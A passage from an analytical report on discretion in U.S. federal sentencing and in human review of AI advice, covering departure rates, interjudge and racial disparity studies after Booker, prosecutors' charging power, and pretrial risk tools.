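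The within-range share rose almost ten points in the three years after its low of 41.9 percent in fiscal year 2022. Prosecutors requesting fewer departures, or handling fewer of the cases that attract them, explain more of this rise than any new deference among judges. Variances hardly changed, slipping from 32.2 to 31.2 percent of cases. The biggest change was in departures that need a prosecution motion. Substantial assistance fell from 10.4 to 8.2 percent of cases and early disposition from about 10 to 6, which together account for about six of the ten points. A growing share of immigration cases could explain only part of the rise. If within-range rates for immigration and other cases had been the same in 2022 as in 2025, immigration would have had to be only about 5 percent of the 2022 caseload to produce the 41.9 percent figure, and its actual share was far larger.

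The share of sentences within range varied widely by district, with 11.8 percent in Northern California and 76.4 percent in Western Texas. The Northern Mariana Islands had a slightly higher share than Western Texas, but only 17 cases. Without Western Texas, which sentenced 10,142 people, the national share would fall to 46.9 percent.

These figures can mislead as measures of how independent the local judges are, as two districts on the Mexican border show. Southern California had 27.4 percent of its sentences within range, barely a third of the Western Texas figure. Yet variances were only 10.3 percent of its cases, against 21 percent in Western Texas. Nearly half of Southern California's sentences were early-disposition departures, which Western Texas used only 12 times in the whole year. This difference in prosecution policy makes Southern California's judges look far more defiant than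 those in Western Texas. The gap between Georgia's southern and northern districts is harder to explain this way. The southern district had 75 percent of its sentences within range and the northern district 35 percent, neither used early disposition much, and variances were five times as common in the north. Differences in crimes, plea bargains and judges may each account for part of that gap.

### How often people depart from AI recommendations

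Figures for AI tools are scattered and don't all measure the same thing. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, judges departed from the PSA's recommendations in 30 percent of cases in the tool's one randomized field trial. Their review also finds frequent overrides in other studies of courts, and no sign that judges rely too heavily on the scores. In Virginia, the influence of a sentencing tool faded over time. Many lawyers had feared the opposite, that judges would come to simply defer to the scores.

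The 3 percent refusal rate for Claude Code is much lower, although the formal rule in both settings is that the person may say no. Part of the difference must come from the task. A coding agent proposes steps toward something the user has just asked for, while a pretrial tool gives advice the judge never requested about a defendant whom only the judge can see.

Another part comes from which cases researchers count. Berger and colleagues found that people rejected correct advice 66 percent of the time and wrong advice 80 percent of the time, but these rates cover only cases in which the person had begun with a different answer. Across all cases, including the many in which the person and the AI agreed from the start, people rejected the advice roughly a quarter of the time.

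Agreement is also different from influence. Suppose a tool recommends release on easy terms for 80 percent of defendants, and a judge who never looks at the score gives such terms to 75 percent. If the recommendations and decisions were unrelated, they would match on easy terms in 60 percent of cases and on stricter terms in 5 percent, so the judge would appear to follow the tool 65 percent of the time. A follow rate of 70 percent therefore doesn't mean that the score determined the outcome in 70 percent of cases. One laboratory experiment that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe measured influence directly by asking people for a prediction before and after they saw an algorithm's advice. Participants changed their predictions in 7 percent of cases.

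How an institution turns predictions into advice also affects how often people depart from that advice. The economist Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky between 2011 and 2013, when the recommendations changed but the predictions behind them did not. Judges' decisions changed too, so they were responding to the advice and not only to the information in it. By rewriting its recommendation grid, a county can change both what its judges do and how often they appear to disagree, even if it keeps the same risk tool. The measured departure rate would have changed even if the judges had ignored the new advice, because their decisions would have been compared with different recommendations.

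Some people never look at the recommendation. Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, gave public defenders software that predicted the sentence a client would receive. The lawyers had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure any effect on sentencing. In interviews, the lawyers said it was hard to change their routines and doubted that the benefits would justify the effort. Some distrusted the algorithm because it lacked information they had, even though its predictions were still better than their intuition.

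Those doubts are partly reasonable. A lawyer who knows the judge and has met the client has information the software lacks, and a small gain in accuracy may not be worth another step in a busy day. But the lawyers could hardly have learned when the software was right without trying it. *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), a study of judges who resisted a tool for predicting reoffending, uses this kind of neglect to argue against such tools in general, because they take resources to build and have not shown benefits in practice. Departure statistics would miss this neglect. If a lawyer opens the software for 10 clients out of 200 and accepts its prediction each time, the recorded departure rate is zero.

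### What a departure rate can show

Suppose four people each review 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations. Two work with a good AI system, which is wrong 20 times in 1,000, and two with a weak one, which is wrong 200 times. Departing from a wrong recommendation corrects it, and departing from a right one creates an error.

| Reviewer | Departures from wrong advice | Departures from right advice | Departure rate | Errors in final decisions |
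|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, good AI | 18 of 20 | 2 of 980 | 2% | 4 |
| Rubber-stamping, weak AI | 4 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 2% | 212 |
| Careful, weak AI | 170 of 200 | 30 of 800 | 20% | 60 |
| Stubborn, good AI | 4 of 20 | 196 of 980 | 20% | 212 |

The first two reviewers both depart from 2 percent of recommendations, but one makes 4 errors and the other 212. The last two both depart from 20 percent, with 60 errors and 212. A manager who saw only the departure rates would treat the reviewers in each pair as equals. The rubber-stamper and the stubborn reviewer are more like each other than like the careful reviewers. Although the stubborn reviewer departs more often, both are exactly as likely to depart from right advice as from wrong advice.

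The algebra is short. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, s the share of wrong ones the person rejects, and f the share of right ones the person rejects. The departure rate is

d = e·s + (1 − e)·f

and the share of final decisions that are wrong is

e·(1 − s) + (1 − e)·f = e + d − 2·e·s.

The same d can come from many combinations of e, s and f. Departures reduce the number of errors only if 2·e·s is greater than d, which means that more than half of them must be from wrong recommendations. This requirement changes if rejecting a correct recommendation and following a wrong one are not equally bad. A programmer who refuses five harmless commands for every one that would have deleted a database is doing well, because a needless refusal wastes a few seconds.

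The departure rate is more informative when the AI's error rate is also known. A person cannot catch more errors than they make departures, so if the error rate e is higher than the departure rate d, at least e − d of all recommendations are errors that the person accepts. If 5 percent of the commands Claude Code proposed were bad and its user refused 3 percent, at least 2 percent of all commands would be bad ones that the user approved. If only 0.5 percent were bad, at least five in six refusals would block an acceptable command. Anthropic's worry about habit is more persuasive in the first case than in the second, although the approval rate is 97 percent in both.

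There is no known value of e for sentencing, so nobody can tell from 11.8 percent in Northern California or 76.4 percent in Western Texas which district's judges are more careful. The rate also counts every departure equally, whether it is a sentence of 23 months on a range of 24 to 30 or the probation given to Moon Seals.

Setting a target for the departure rate would make matters worse. Suppose a manager decides that the rubber-stamping reviewer in the table is too passive and demands departures in 20 percent of cases. If the reviewer complies without learning to recognize bad advice, he or she will depart from 160 right recommendations and 40 wrong ones. Errors will rise from 212 to 320, even though the departure rate will match that of the careful reviewer with the same AI.

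## How discretion affects consistency between decision-makers

The 1974 experiment compared judges only on paper. To measure interjudge disparity in real cases, researchers rely on random assignment, which most federal courts use partly to stop lawyers from shopping for a favorable judge. Over many cases, every judge in a courthouse should get about the same mix of crimes and defendants, so a lasting difference in average sentences suggests that the judges themselves sentence differently.

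### Separating judges from luck

*Measuring Interjudge Sentencing Disparity* (Anderson, Kling and Stith, 1999) illustrates the measure with two imaginary judges. Judge Harsh sentences a fraud offender to 11 months and a violent offender to 63, an average of 37. Judge Lenient sentences the same kinds of offender to 9 and 57 months, an average of 33. The gap between their averages is 4 months, or 11 percent of the overall average of 35. The gap is 20 percent for fraud and 10 percent for violence, so the overall figure mostly reflects the crimes with long sentences.

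Judges' average sentences also differ by luck, because one judge may happen to get more serious cases. In the courts that Anderson and colleagues studied, the average sentence in 1986–87 was 29 months, with a standard deviation of 57, and each judge had about 80 cases. Two judges with identical habits would therefore differ by about 7 months on average. The raw gap between judges was about 9 months, so much of it could have been luck. Using a statistical model, the researchers estimated the real difference at 4.9 months.

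Anderson and colleagues also had to check that cases were assigned to judges at random. Some clerks drew judges' names from a deck of cards, and others spun envelopes in a hopper. But some offices did not assign cases at random, and semi-retired judges can often choose what they hear. The researchers interviewed clerks and tested whether each judge's share of drug, fraud and violent cases was consistent with random assignment. They dropped the offices that failed, leaving 26 offices with 77,201 cases, or 27 percent of the federal total.

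### Before and after the guidelines

The expected gap between two judges in the same office fell from 17 percent of the average sentence in 1986–87 to 11 percent in 1988–93, after the guidelines took effect. In months, the gap fell proportionally less, from 4.9 to 3.9, because sentences had become longer. Comparisons limited to the same judges gave similar results, so the drop was not caused by new judges replacing old ones. However, the most cautious of these comparisons, which left out the transitional year of 1988, showed a fall only from 17 to 13 percent, small enough that it could be due to chance.

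Hofer, Blackwell and Ruback (1999), in *Effect of the Federal Sentencing Guidelines on Interjudge Sentencing Disparity*, measured how much of the variation in sentences came from the judge. They compared 42 judges who were active in both 1984–85 and 1994–95. The judge's share of the variation fell from 2.32 to 1.24 percent, but the judge's effect in months hardly changed, from 7.87 to 7.61. The share fell mainly because the standard deviation of all sentences rose from about 52 months to about 68.

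The choice of judge therefore affected a defendant's sentence by about as many months in 1995 as in 1985. When Hofer and colleagues widened the comparison to 41 cities, without requiring the same judges in both periods, the judge's share of the variation in sentences again fell, from 2.40 to 1.64 percent, while the judge's effect on the sentence rose from 8.9 to 9.7 months. The guidelines seem to have done more to keep disparity from growing in proportion to sentence length than to reduce the prison time that depended on the judge.

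A share of 1 or 2 percent can still matter, because nearly 8 months in prison is a long time for the person serving it. The share is small because federal sentences run from probation to decades in prison, so differences between cases will always account for most of the variation. Anderson and colleagues compare this with schooling, which explains only a small part of the variation in wages even though average wages differ a good deal between education levels.

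Comparing judges' average sentences can also understate disparity. Suppose one judge gives 20 months for fraud and 40 for drugs, and another gives 40 for fraud and 20 for drugs. With equal numbers of each crime, both average 30 months and the measured disparity is zero, yet every defendant's sentence would differ by 20 months depending on the judge. Hofer and colleagues call the difference in averages the "tip of the iceberg" for this reason. In their 42-judge comparison, disagreements over particular types of crime accounted for a further 5.15 percent of the variation before the guidelines and 6.94 percent after. In the 41 cities, however, this share fell from 6.04 to 4.80 percent, so it is unclear whether the guidelines reduced this kind of disagreement.

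Congress also introduced heavy mandatory minimum sentences for drug crimes in 1986, and Anderson and colleagues suspect that these caused a substantial part of the fall in disparity. The timing supports them, because judges applied the guidelines to only about half of the cases filed in 1988 and 1989, yet disparity had already dropped. The abolition of parole also complicates the comparison, because parole officials had used their own table to set release dates, which probably evened out some of the differences between judges. Disparity in time served may therefore have fallen less than disparity in the sentences announced in court.

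### After the guidelines became advisory

Ryan Scott did the first study of the period after *Booker*, covering 2,262 cases sentenced by ten judges in the Boston courthouse between 2001 and 2008. He found that the judge's effect on sentence length had almost doubled. In cases without a mandatory minimum, the average sentences of the court's harsher and more lenient judges came to differ by more than two years. Some judges still sentenced below the range in about 16 percent of cases, as they had before, while others did so in as many as 53 percent. Yang points out that several of Scott's statistical results could have been due to chance, and that disparity grew more in Boston than in the average courthouse.

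Yang's 2013 analysis used 270,334 cases from 163 courthouses that passed a test for random assignment of cases to judges. It measures the effect of being assigned a judge one standard deviation harsher than the courthouse average, or harsher than roughly five colleagues in six. The last column of the table shows the effect on how often judges sentenced below the range without a prosecution request based on the defendant's cooperation.

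| Period | Extra months, all cases | Extra months, no mandatory minimum | Difference in below-range rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2000 – April 2003 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 points |
| May 2003 – January 2005, departures restricted | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.2 points |
| January 2005 – November 2007, guidelines advisory | 4.7 | 2.4 | 5.9 points |
| December 2007 – September 2009, after two further rulings | 5.3 | 3.3 | 7.4 points |

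The two rulings, *Gall* and *Kimbrough*, made appeals courts more deferential and allowed judges to reject a guideline because they disagreed with its policy. Yang concludes that disparity doubled, and it did between the first and last rows. But half of the increase in the first column came before *Booker*, when Congress had just made departures harder. In cases without a mandatory minimum, disparity was about the same at the end as in 2003–05. The estimates are imprecise, but they do not fit a simple account in which sentences diverged once judges got more freedom.

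The figures on below-range sentences fit that account much better. Judges differed less in how often they sentenced below the range when Congress restricted departures, and more when the Supreme Court loosened the rules. Discretion clearly increased differences in how often judges departed, but its effect on sentence length is harder to isolate.

Prosecutors may explain part of the gap between the two measures. The published version of the study, *Have Interjudge Sentencing Disparities Increased in an Advisory Guidelines Regime?* (Yang 2014), finds that prosecutors appear to apply mandatory minimums selectively, depending on the judge. Random assignment makes judges' caseloads alike at the start, but if a prosecutor adds a charge after learning who the judge is, the resulting sentence still counts toward that judge's average. Yang also finds that judges appointed after *Booker* were less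 attached to the guidelines than those who had worked under the binding version, so differences between judges would probably grow as the earlier judges retired.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Intra-City Differences in Federal Sentencing Practices* (2019) covered 413 judges in 30 cities from 2005 to 2017. It measured the percentage difference between each sentence and the bottom of the guideline range, then compared each judge's average with the city's average. For example, a judge who averages 25 percent below the bottom of the range in a city that averages 15 percent below is 10 percentage points more lenient than the city. The differences between judges widened in most of the cities after *Booker* and again after the 2007 rulings, then continued to widen more slowly through 2017. A few cities became more consistent.

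This study excluded cases where a mandatory minimum overrode the guideline range or where prosecutors had requested a lower sentence for cooperation or an early plea. This removed about half the cases but brought the measure closer to the judges' own decisions. The study has no figures from before *Booker*, so it can show that differences between judges grew under advisory guidelines, but it can't compare them with differences under binding guidelines.

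### What agreement between judges leaves out

Tight rules can also move discretion to people whom these studies do not measure. Under the binding guidelines, a judge could go below the range for a defendant's cooperation only if the prosecutor asked. Anderson and colleagues report that judges did so in 8.5 percent of cases in Connecticut in 1994 and in 49.3 percent in eastern Pennsylvania. An undercover agent often decided how many grams of a drug to buy, and the guidelines based the sentence on that weight. A judge with more freedom might have corrected for such differences. Two judges who follow the same table will pass them on to the sentences, but a study that compares only the judges will find perfect agreement.

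Judges can also agree because they ignore relevant facts. If one defendant deserves 20 months and another 40, and every judge gives both of them 30, interjudge disparity is zero but each sentence is wrong by 10 months. Hofer and colleagues accept that treating unlike offenders alike is as much a failure as treating like offenders differently, but it is hard to decide which offenders are alike. They give the example of defendants who care for young children. Many people would spare them from prison, but a childless defendant guilty of the same crime might find that unfair. TRAC, a research center at Syracuse University that publishes judges' sentencing records, also cautions in *Equal Justice and Sentencing Practices Among Federal District Court Judges* that a difference between judges is not automatically an unwarranted disparity.

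Kate Stith, who had helped measure the fall in disparity under the binding guidelines, later argued in *Booker Rules* (Baron-Evans and Stith, 2012) that the advisory guidelines made federal sentencing more rational and transparent. The paper cites a 2010 survey in which 75 percent of federal trial judges thought the advisory system best served the purposes of sentencing, and 3 percent preferred the binding one. Judges have a stake in their own discretion, but only 8 percent wanted no guidelines at all.

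Attention to individual circumstances can justify different sentences for different defendants, but it cannot explain why one judge is consistently five months harsher than a colleague when cases are assigned at random. Both judges see similar defendants on average, so at least one of them must be too harsh or too lenient overall. The need to consider individual circumstances is a stronger objection to rules that remove differences between judges by stopping all of them from responding to relevant facts.

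### Whether AI advice makes its users more alike

Judges can differ in both how many defendants they jail and which ones. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues examined both in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), a study of bail in New York City that used an algorithm to predict defendants' risk. Suppose a lenient judge jails 10 defendants in 100 and a strict one jails 30. If both ranked defendants by risk in the same way, the strict judge would jail the same 10 and the 20 next riskiest. Kleinberg and colleagues found that the additional defendants whom stricter judges jailed came from across the whole range of predicted risk. Requiring every judge to jail 20 in 100 would therefore leave much of the disagreement in place.

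A risk tool can give decision-makers a common ranking because it produces the same score whenever the recorded facts are the same. Whether their decisions become more alike depends on how they use the score. Suppose two judges would estimate a defendant's risk at 20 and 40 percent without the tool. The table shows their estimates after each sees the tool's figure and either moves halfway toward it or ignores it.

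| Tool's estimate | Who moves toward it | First judge | Second judge | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | – | 20% | 40% | 20 points |
| 30% | Both | 25% | 35% | 10 points |
| 60% | Both | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| 60% | Only the second | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

If both judges give the tool's advice the same weight, their estimates move closer together whatever figure it recommends, but if only one takes the advice into account, their estimates can move further apart. The Boston judges also responded unevenly when the guidelines became advisory. Some departed from the guidelines no more often than before, while others did so three times as often.

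Closer estimates do not guarantee more consistent decisions either. If both judges detain anyone they put above 45 percent, they would both release this defendant without a tool. In the third row, their estimates are closer together, but one judge releases the defendant and the other detains. To find out whether a tool has made its staff more consistent, an organization has to compare their decisions as well as their estimates.

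There is little direct evidence on how discretion affects consistency between decision-makers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found substantial gaps in research on how judges differ in their responses to AI advice, and concluded that such advice has so far changed pretrial and sentencing decisions modestly at most. If so, it cannot have made those decisions much more consistent. The sentencing guidelines had a larger effect on consistency while they were binding, but unlike most AI advice, they had legal force.

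A bank or hospital could find out for itself by using the courts' method: assigning cases to staff at random, then comparing their decisions before and after introducing the tool. It would need many cases. If two loan officers both approve 70 percent of applicants in the long run, and each decides 100 applications, their approval rates will differ by about 5 percentage points on average through luck alone. If a gap that size closes after the tool is introduced, the change may only reflect which applicants each officer happened to get.

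### The cost of a shared error

Consistency makes decisions fairer only if the common standard is reasonably good. Suppose 50 judges each sentence 200 defendants. Each judge is consistently too harsh or too lenient, typically by 6 months, and the judges' errors are unrelated. A sentencing table that every judge followed would make every sentence 4 months too long. The typical error, calculated as before from the average squared error, is 6 months without the table and 4 months with it, so the table is more accurate for individual defendants.

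The judges produce a smaller net error than the table. The table adds 40,000 months of unjustified prison time across the 10,000 defendants. With the judges, excess months in some courtrooms partly cancel missing months in others, leaving a typical net error of only about 8,500 months in either direction. An average of n unrelated errors shrinks in proportion to the square root of n, while a shared error does not shrink. Here n is the number of judges, 50, rather than the number of defendants, because each judge repeats the same error 200 times. Judges who trained at the same schools and read the same news will also share some errors, which reduces the cancellation.

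Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in totals such as the size of the prison population or a bank's losses, but that is no comfort to a defendant who gets 6 months too many while another gets 6 too few. Whether decision-makers make the same errors also matters to people who can apply more than once. If five lenders each wrongly reject 10 percent of sound applicants, and their errors are unrelated, all five will reject only one sound applicant in 100,000. If they all follow the same system's advice, and it has the same error rate, all five will reject one in ten.

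When decision-makers share an error, it often falls repeatedly on the same kind of person. The federal sentencing guidelines long treated one gram of crack cocaine like 100 grams of powder cocaine. Anderson and colleagues do not count the difference in sentences between the two drugs as disparity, because it does not depend on the judge. Suppose the rule led to 60 months where 40 would have been right. If every judge applied it, interjudge disparity would be zero and every sentence would be 20 months too long. *Kimbrough* allowed judges to reject the rule. If half of them did and gave 40 months, the average error would fall to 10 months, but the two groups of judges would then differ by 20 months. An interjudge study would count this improvement as a loss of consistency.

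Disagreement between decision-makers also produces evidence that would be missing if they all decided alike. When judges with similar caseloads reach different results, people can ask which of them is right. Kleinberg and colleagues used such differences to reduce the selective labels problem, because lenient judges had released people whom stricter judges would have jailed. If every judge had followed the same recommendation to detain those people, the records could not have shown that the recommendation was wrong.

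## How discretion affects racial disparities

Judges who agree with one another may all be harsher toward Black defendants, so researchers need to measure racial gaps separately from interjudge disparity. They have disagreed for years about whether *Booker* widened racial gaps. Justice Stevens, who dissented in the case, thought the ruling was certain to bring back the kind of disparities Congress had tried to eliminate in 1984. The Sentencing Commission's studies seemed to support his prediction, but other researchers examined many of the same cases and found no increase they could attribute to judges.

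### The Sentencing Commission's figures

In 2010 the Commission reported that the gap in sentence length between Black and white men had roughly quadrupled. *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity* (Starr and Rehavi, 2013) gives the figures from that report and a later update. Just before *Booker*, when Congress was restricting departures, Black men received sentences 5.5 percent longer than otherwise similar white men. After *Booker* the gap was 15.2 percent. After *Gall* and *Kimbrough* it was 23.3 percent in the 2010 report and 19.5 percent in the update, which covered more years. The Commission cited these results when it asked Congress for tighter limits on judges.

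What counts as "otherwise similar" depends on which characteristics the study controls for, or holds constant. The Commission controlled for the sentence the guidelines recommended, any mandatory minimum, and whether the judge had departed from the range and in which direction.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's 2017 report put the gap at 19.1 percent. For fiscal years 2017 to 2021, the Commission (2023) found a gap of 13.4 percent for Black men and 11.2 percent for Hispanic men. The Commission changed its methods between the two reports, so the drop from 19.1 to 13.4 percent does not establish that the gap shrank.

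Among men sentenced to prison, the 2023 gap in sentence length between Black and white defendants was only 4.7 percent. That comparison leaves out the choice between prison and probation, and Black men were 23.4 percent less likely than white men to get probation. Suppose 10 of 100 white defendants get probation and 90 get 50 months in prison, while 8 of 100 Black defendants get probation and 92 get 52 months. The gap among those in prison is 4 percent. If probation counts as zero months, the averages for all defendants are 45 and 47.8 months, a gap of 6 percent. The Commission's gap grew by more than this when probation was included, probably because its model measures proportional differences, which are very large between no prison and even a short term.

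The 4.7 percent figure may also understate how differently judges treat the people they imprison. If a white defendant with a borderline case gets probation and a Black defendant with the same case gets six months, the Black defendants in prison will include more people with minor cases. That should lower their average sentence, so even equal averages would conceal harsher treatment. The gap was in fact widest among short sentences, at 6.8 percent for terms of up to 18 months, and slightly reversed for terms of more than five years.

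In a U.S. Sentencing Commission (2023) news release, the Commission's chair, Judge Carlton Reeves, acknowledged that missing data on police and prosecutorial decisions limited what the study could show about the causes.

### How a control can hide a disparity

The missing data matter because prosecutors help determine the recommended range through the charges they choose and the facts they agree to in plea bargains. A study that controls for the range treats it as a measure of what the defendant did, so its estimate of racial disparity leaves out any bias in those earlier decisions.

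The table imagines Black and white defendants who have committed identical crimes. All figures are in months.

| Situation | Bottom of range, white / Black | Sentence, white / Black | Gap after controlling for range | Actual gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biased charges, judges follow the range | 40 / 50 | 40 / 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Equal charges, biased judges | 45 / 45 | 43 / 47 | 4 | 4 |
| Biased charges, judges correct them | 40 / 50 | 45 / 45 | –10 | 0 |

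If a court system moved from biased charges to biased judges, the actual racial gap in sentences would fall from 10 months to 4, but a comparison that controls for the charge would show it growing from 0 to 4. If judges instead corrected the biased charges, everyone would get the same sentence, but the same comparison would make the judges look biased against white defendants.

Starr and Rehavi call this a "changing yardstick" and found signs of it in federal data. They linked records from four agencies to follow cases from arrest to sentence, and controlled for the arrest offense (in 430 categories), criminal history, and other facts fixed before the prosecutor chose a charge, rather than for the recommended range. They then estimated the racial gap in 2003 and 2009 under different controls.

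| Main control | Gap in 2003 | Gap in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| Offense at arrest | 12.7 months | 10.6 months |
| Recommended range and mandatory minimum | 3.2 months | 6.5 months |
| The same, plus whether the judge departed | 0.9 months | 4.2 months |

The gap widens under the Commission's controls but narrows slightly when defendants are compared from arrest, and that narrowing could be due to chance. The trends differ mainly because, by 2009, Black and white defendants arrested for similar offenses were ending up with more similar offense levels. The difference had shrunk by nearly one level, or about five months in an average case. Controlling for the range therefore excluded less of the total gap than before.

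Controlling for departures removes still more of the disparity. If judges had used their new freedom mostly to benefit white defendants, they would have created the gap the critics feared, but the Commission's method would have excluded much of it from its estimate.

The offense at arrest is an imperfect control too. It leaves out the quantity of drugs or the money lost in a fraud, and it reflects police decisions about whom to arrest and for what. Starr and Rehavi checked drug quantities in the years with reliable data and found they made little difference. They still call the remaining gap unexplained and do not claim to have proved discrimination. The Commission's figures are also still useful, because they show that Black and white defendants with the same range received increasingly different sentences. But without knowing how fair the ranges were, nobody can tell whether judges were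 adding to a disparity or had stopped correcting one.

### Whether *Booker* caused a change

Any growth in the racial gap after 2005 might have had other causes, because crimes, laws and prosecutors' policies also changed in those years. Starr and Rehavi therefore looked for a sudden change in January 2005 in five circuits where judges had treated the guidelines as binding until the day of the ruling. Departures from the guidelines there rose almost immediately from about 30 to about 40 percent of cases. If judges had already wanted to favor white defendants, the gap should have widened at least somewhat then.

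The racial gap in sentence length did not jump. Departures that prosecutors had not requested rose by 5 to 7 percentage points for white defendants and by 8 to 10 points for Black defendants. The gap seemed to fall by 4 to 15 months, depending on the statistical model, but the evidence for that fall is weak. It was statistically significant in only two of the four models, and the same test found apparent breaks at four of twelve arbitrary dates. The evidence that the gap did not jump is more convincing.

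Yang (2015), by contrast, found in *Free at Last?* that the gap between Black and white defendants' prison sentences grew by two months after *Booker*, or 4 percent of the average sentence. An earlier version of the paper (Yang, 2012) describes this as almost a doubling of the gap, which implies a gap of roughly two months before the ruling and four after. Yang also found larger racial gaps in sentences from judges appointed after *Booker*, who were less attached to the guidelines.

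That finding may explain part of the disagreement. If racial gaps grow as new judges replace old ones, the change will take many years, and testing for a sudden shift in January 2005 will not detect it. Starr and Rehavi acknowledge that their method can only measure immediate effects. However, their comparison, which starts at arrest, shows no widening as late as 2009, so slow turnover among judges cannot fully explain the disagreement.

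### When a mandatory minimum blocks a departure

Fischman and Schanzenbach (2012), in *Racial Disparities Under the Federal Sentencing Guidelines*, examined four changes in the law over about twenty years, some of which tightened the limits on judges while others loosened them. Racial gaps generally shrank or hardly changed when judges had more freedom, except after the Supreme Court's 2007 rulings, when the gaps grew.

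They trace most of this increase to mandatory minimums, which still bound judges after *Booker*. Suppose two defendants have guideline ranges that start at 70 months, and one also faces a mandatory minimum of 60. Under binding guidelines, both get 70. Under advisory guidelines, a judge who thinks 45 months is right for both can give 45 to one but must give 60 to the defendant with the mandatory minimum. The judge has treated them as equally as the law allows, but their sentences now differ by 15 months. If Black defendants face mandatory minimums more often, this will create a racial gap across many cases.

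Two findings support this account. Mandatory minimums applied to minority defendants at a higher rate after 2007, and the racial gap grew mainly in cases that involved guns or long criminal records, where a minimum is more likely to restrict the judge. The second finding is only a partial test, because judges may also be more likely to see a Black defendant as dangerous when the case involves a gun. Still, a general bias among judges should have widened the gap in other cases too.

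Starr and Rehavi found the same pattern at the charging stage. In cases from 2007 to 2009, Black men's sentences were about 50 percent longer than white men's. The offense at arrest, criminal history and other background facts explained most of this gap, leaving about 10 percent. Prosecutors were nearly twice as likely to bring a charge with a mandatory minimum against a Black man as against a comparable white man. Accounting for those charges removed between half and all of the remaining gap.

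### How power moves to prosecutors

Many legal scholars describe discretion in criminal justice as "hydraulic", because restricting it at one stage shifts it to another. The binding guidelines made prosecutors' choice of charges more decisive, though, as Starr and Rehavi point out, they did not give prosecutors more discretion, since prosecutors could already choose charges almost freely. A prosecutor could now come close to promising a lighter sentence for a guilty plea and a heavier one for a conviction at trial. The share of federal convictions that came from guilty pleas rose from 87 percent in the early 1990s to 97 percent in 2004. In a 1996 survey, about three quarters of district judges and chief probation officers said prosecutors had more influence on the final sentence than anyone else, including judges.

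The federal law on guns in drug and violent crimes shows how this can produce a racial gap. It adds at least five years to the sentence, which the judge cannot take off, but a prosecutor can leave the charge out. Starr and Rehavi repeat a former U.S. Attorney's story about an assistant who wanted to drop the gun charge against a drug dealer because the man had grown up on a farm and was "a good ol' boy", and the assistant thought all such men had rifles. Leaving out the charge does not count as a departure, although similar leniency from a judge would.

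After *Booker*, prosecutors could rely less on the guidelines to constrain judges' sentences, but they could still use mandatory minimums. Among cases charged just after the ruling, the racial gap in the use of these minimums widened by 6 to 11 percentage points. Most of this increase came in the first month, and within a few months charging had returned to its earlier trend. Starr and Rehavi speculate that prosecutors had feared a wave of low sentences and relaxed when it did not come. Yang also finds that prosecutors responded to judges' new freedom by charging Black defendants with binding mandatory minimums. Some of the increase in racial disparity that critics blamed on judges may therefore have come from prosecutors' response to the ruling.

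If so, a return to tight limits on judges could backfire, especially if Congress imposed them through more mandatory minimums. It would give prosecutors more power at the stage where Starr and Rehavi found the largest unexplained racial difference. They doubt that strict rules for prosecutors would work either, because the Justice Department had already ordered its lawyers to pursue the most serious charge they could readily prove, and the gaps persisted. Even a rule that did work might shift power to the police, whose decisions are even harder to observe. Starr and Rehavi suggest reducing mandatory minimums instead, so that each prosecutor's choice has less effect.

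### Power over an AI system's inputs and thresholds

When an organization forbids overrides of an AI system, it shifts power from overseers to the people who enter the facts and those who decide which scores lead to which advice. Kentucky's pretrial risk tool is simple enough to show both shifts.

*Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reproduces the scoring rules that applied from March 2011 to July 2013. A defendant got 7 points for having another case pending, 2 for a history of drug or alcohol abuse, and 2 for lacking a verified local address, among other items. Totals up to 5 counted as low risk, 6 to 13 as moderate, and 14 to 24 as high. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) reports that an address counted as verified only if at least five people, reached through the defendant's cell phone, could confirm it. A defendant with 12 points and a verified address would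 have scored 14, and been rated high risk, if only four people had answered. If the judge had to set money bail for everyone rated high risk, the officer making the calls would in effect be making that decision.

In June 2011 the legislature set the threshold for leniency by recommending that judges set no money bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores, who made up about 90 percent of cases. Black defendants averaged 6.4 points and white defendants 5.3, mostly because of differences in missed court dates and past convictions. Under this threshold, the share of defendants who qualified for the lenient recommendation was only 3.3 percentage points lower for Black defendants than for white defendants. But white defendants were 10 percentage points more likely to be rated low risk, so recommending leniency only for low-risk defendants would have made the racial gap in recommendations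 about three times as large, even with the same scores.

An organization that audits its staff can repeat the Commission's mistake. Suppose a bank compares how often its loan officers override the AI system for Black and white applicants who received the same recommendation. If the officers never override, the bank will find no racial gap, even if whoever chose the cutoff or recorded applicants' incomes created a large one. To find that gap, the bank has to compare outcomes for applicants who were alike on facts fixed before anyone entered data or chose a cutoff.

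### Who benefits when judges depart from a risk score

In the early 2000s, Virginia gave its judges a risk tool for people convicted of nonviolent drug, theft and fraud felonies. The tool recommended that low-risk defendants get an alternative to jail or prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2024) found that the tool changed sentences but that judges departed from it in systematic ways. An earlier version (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) reported that defendants who scored just low enough for the lenient recommendation were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up than those who narrowly missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Yet fewer than half of the defendants with that recommendation avoided jail or prison. Overall incarceration for these crimes stayed the same because judges became harsher toward people without the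 recommendation. Reoffending did not clearly fall.

A second Virginia tool, for sex offenders, could only raise the top of the recommended sentencing range. Sentences for rape still fell by about 24 percent after its introduction. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score protected judges from public anger if they were lenient and the person later reoffended.

The departures in nonviolent cases helped young defendants. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending and counted heavily in the score, but judges have traditionally treated it as a reason for mercy. After judges began using the tool, the chance of incarceration for defendants under 23 rose by 4 percentage points relative to older ones, and their sentences by 12 percent. In a simulation where judges followed every recommendation, the increases were 15 points and 53 percent. The departures made the tool less effective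 at incarcerating likely reoffenders, but a judge who thinks a 20-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old has a lawful reason to depart.

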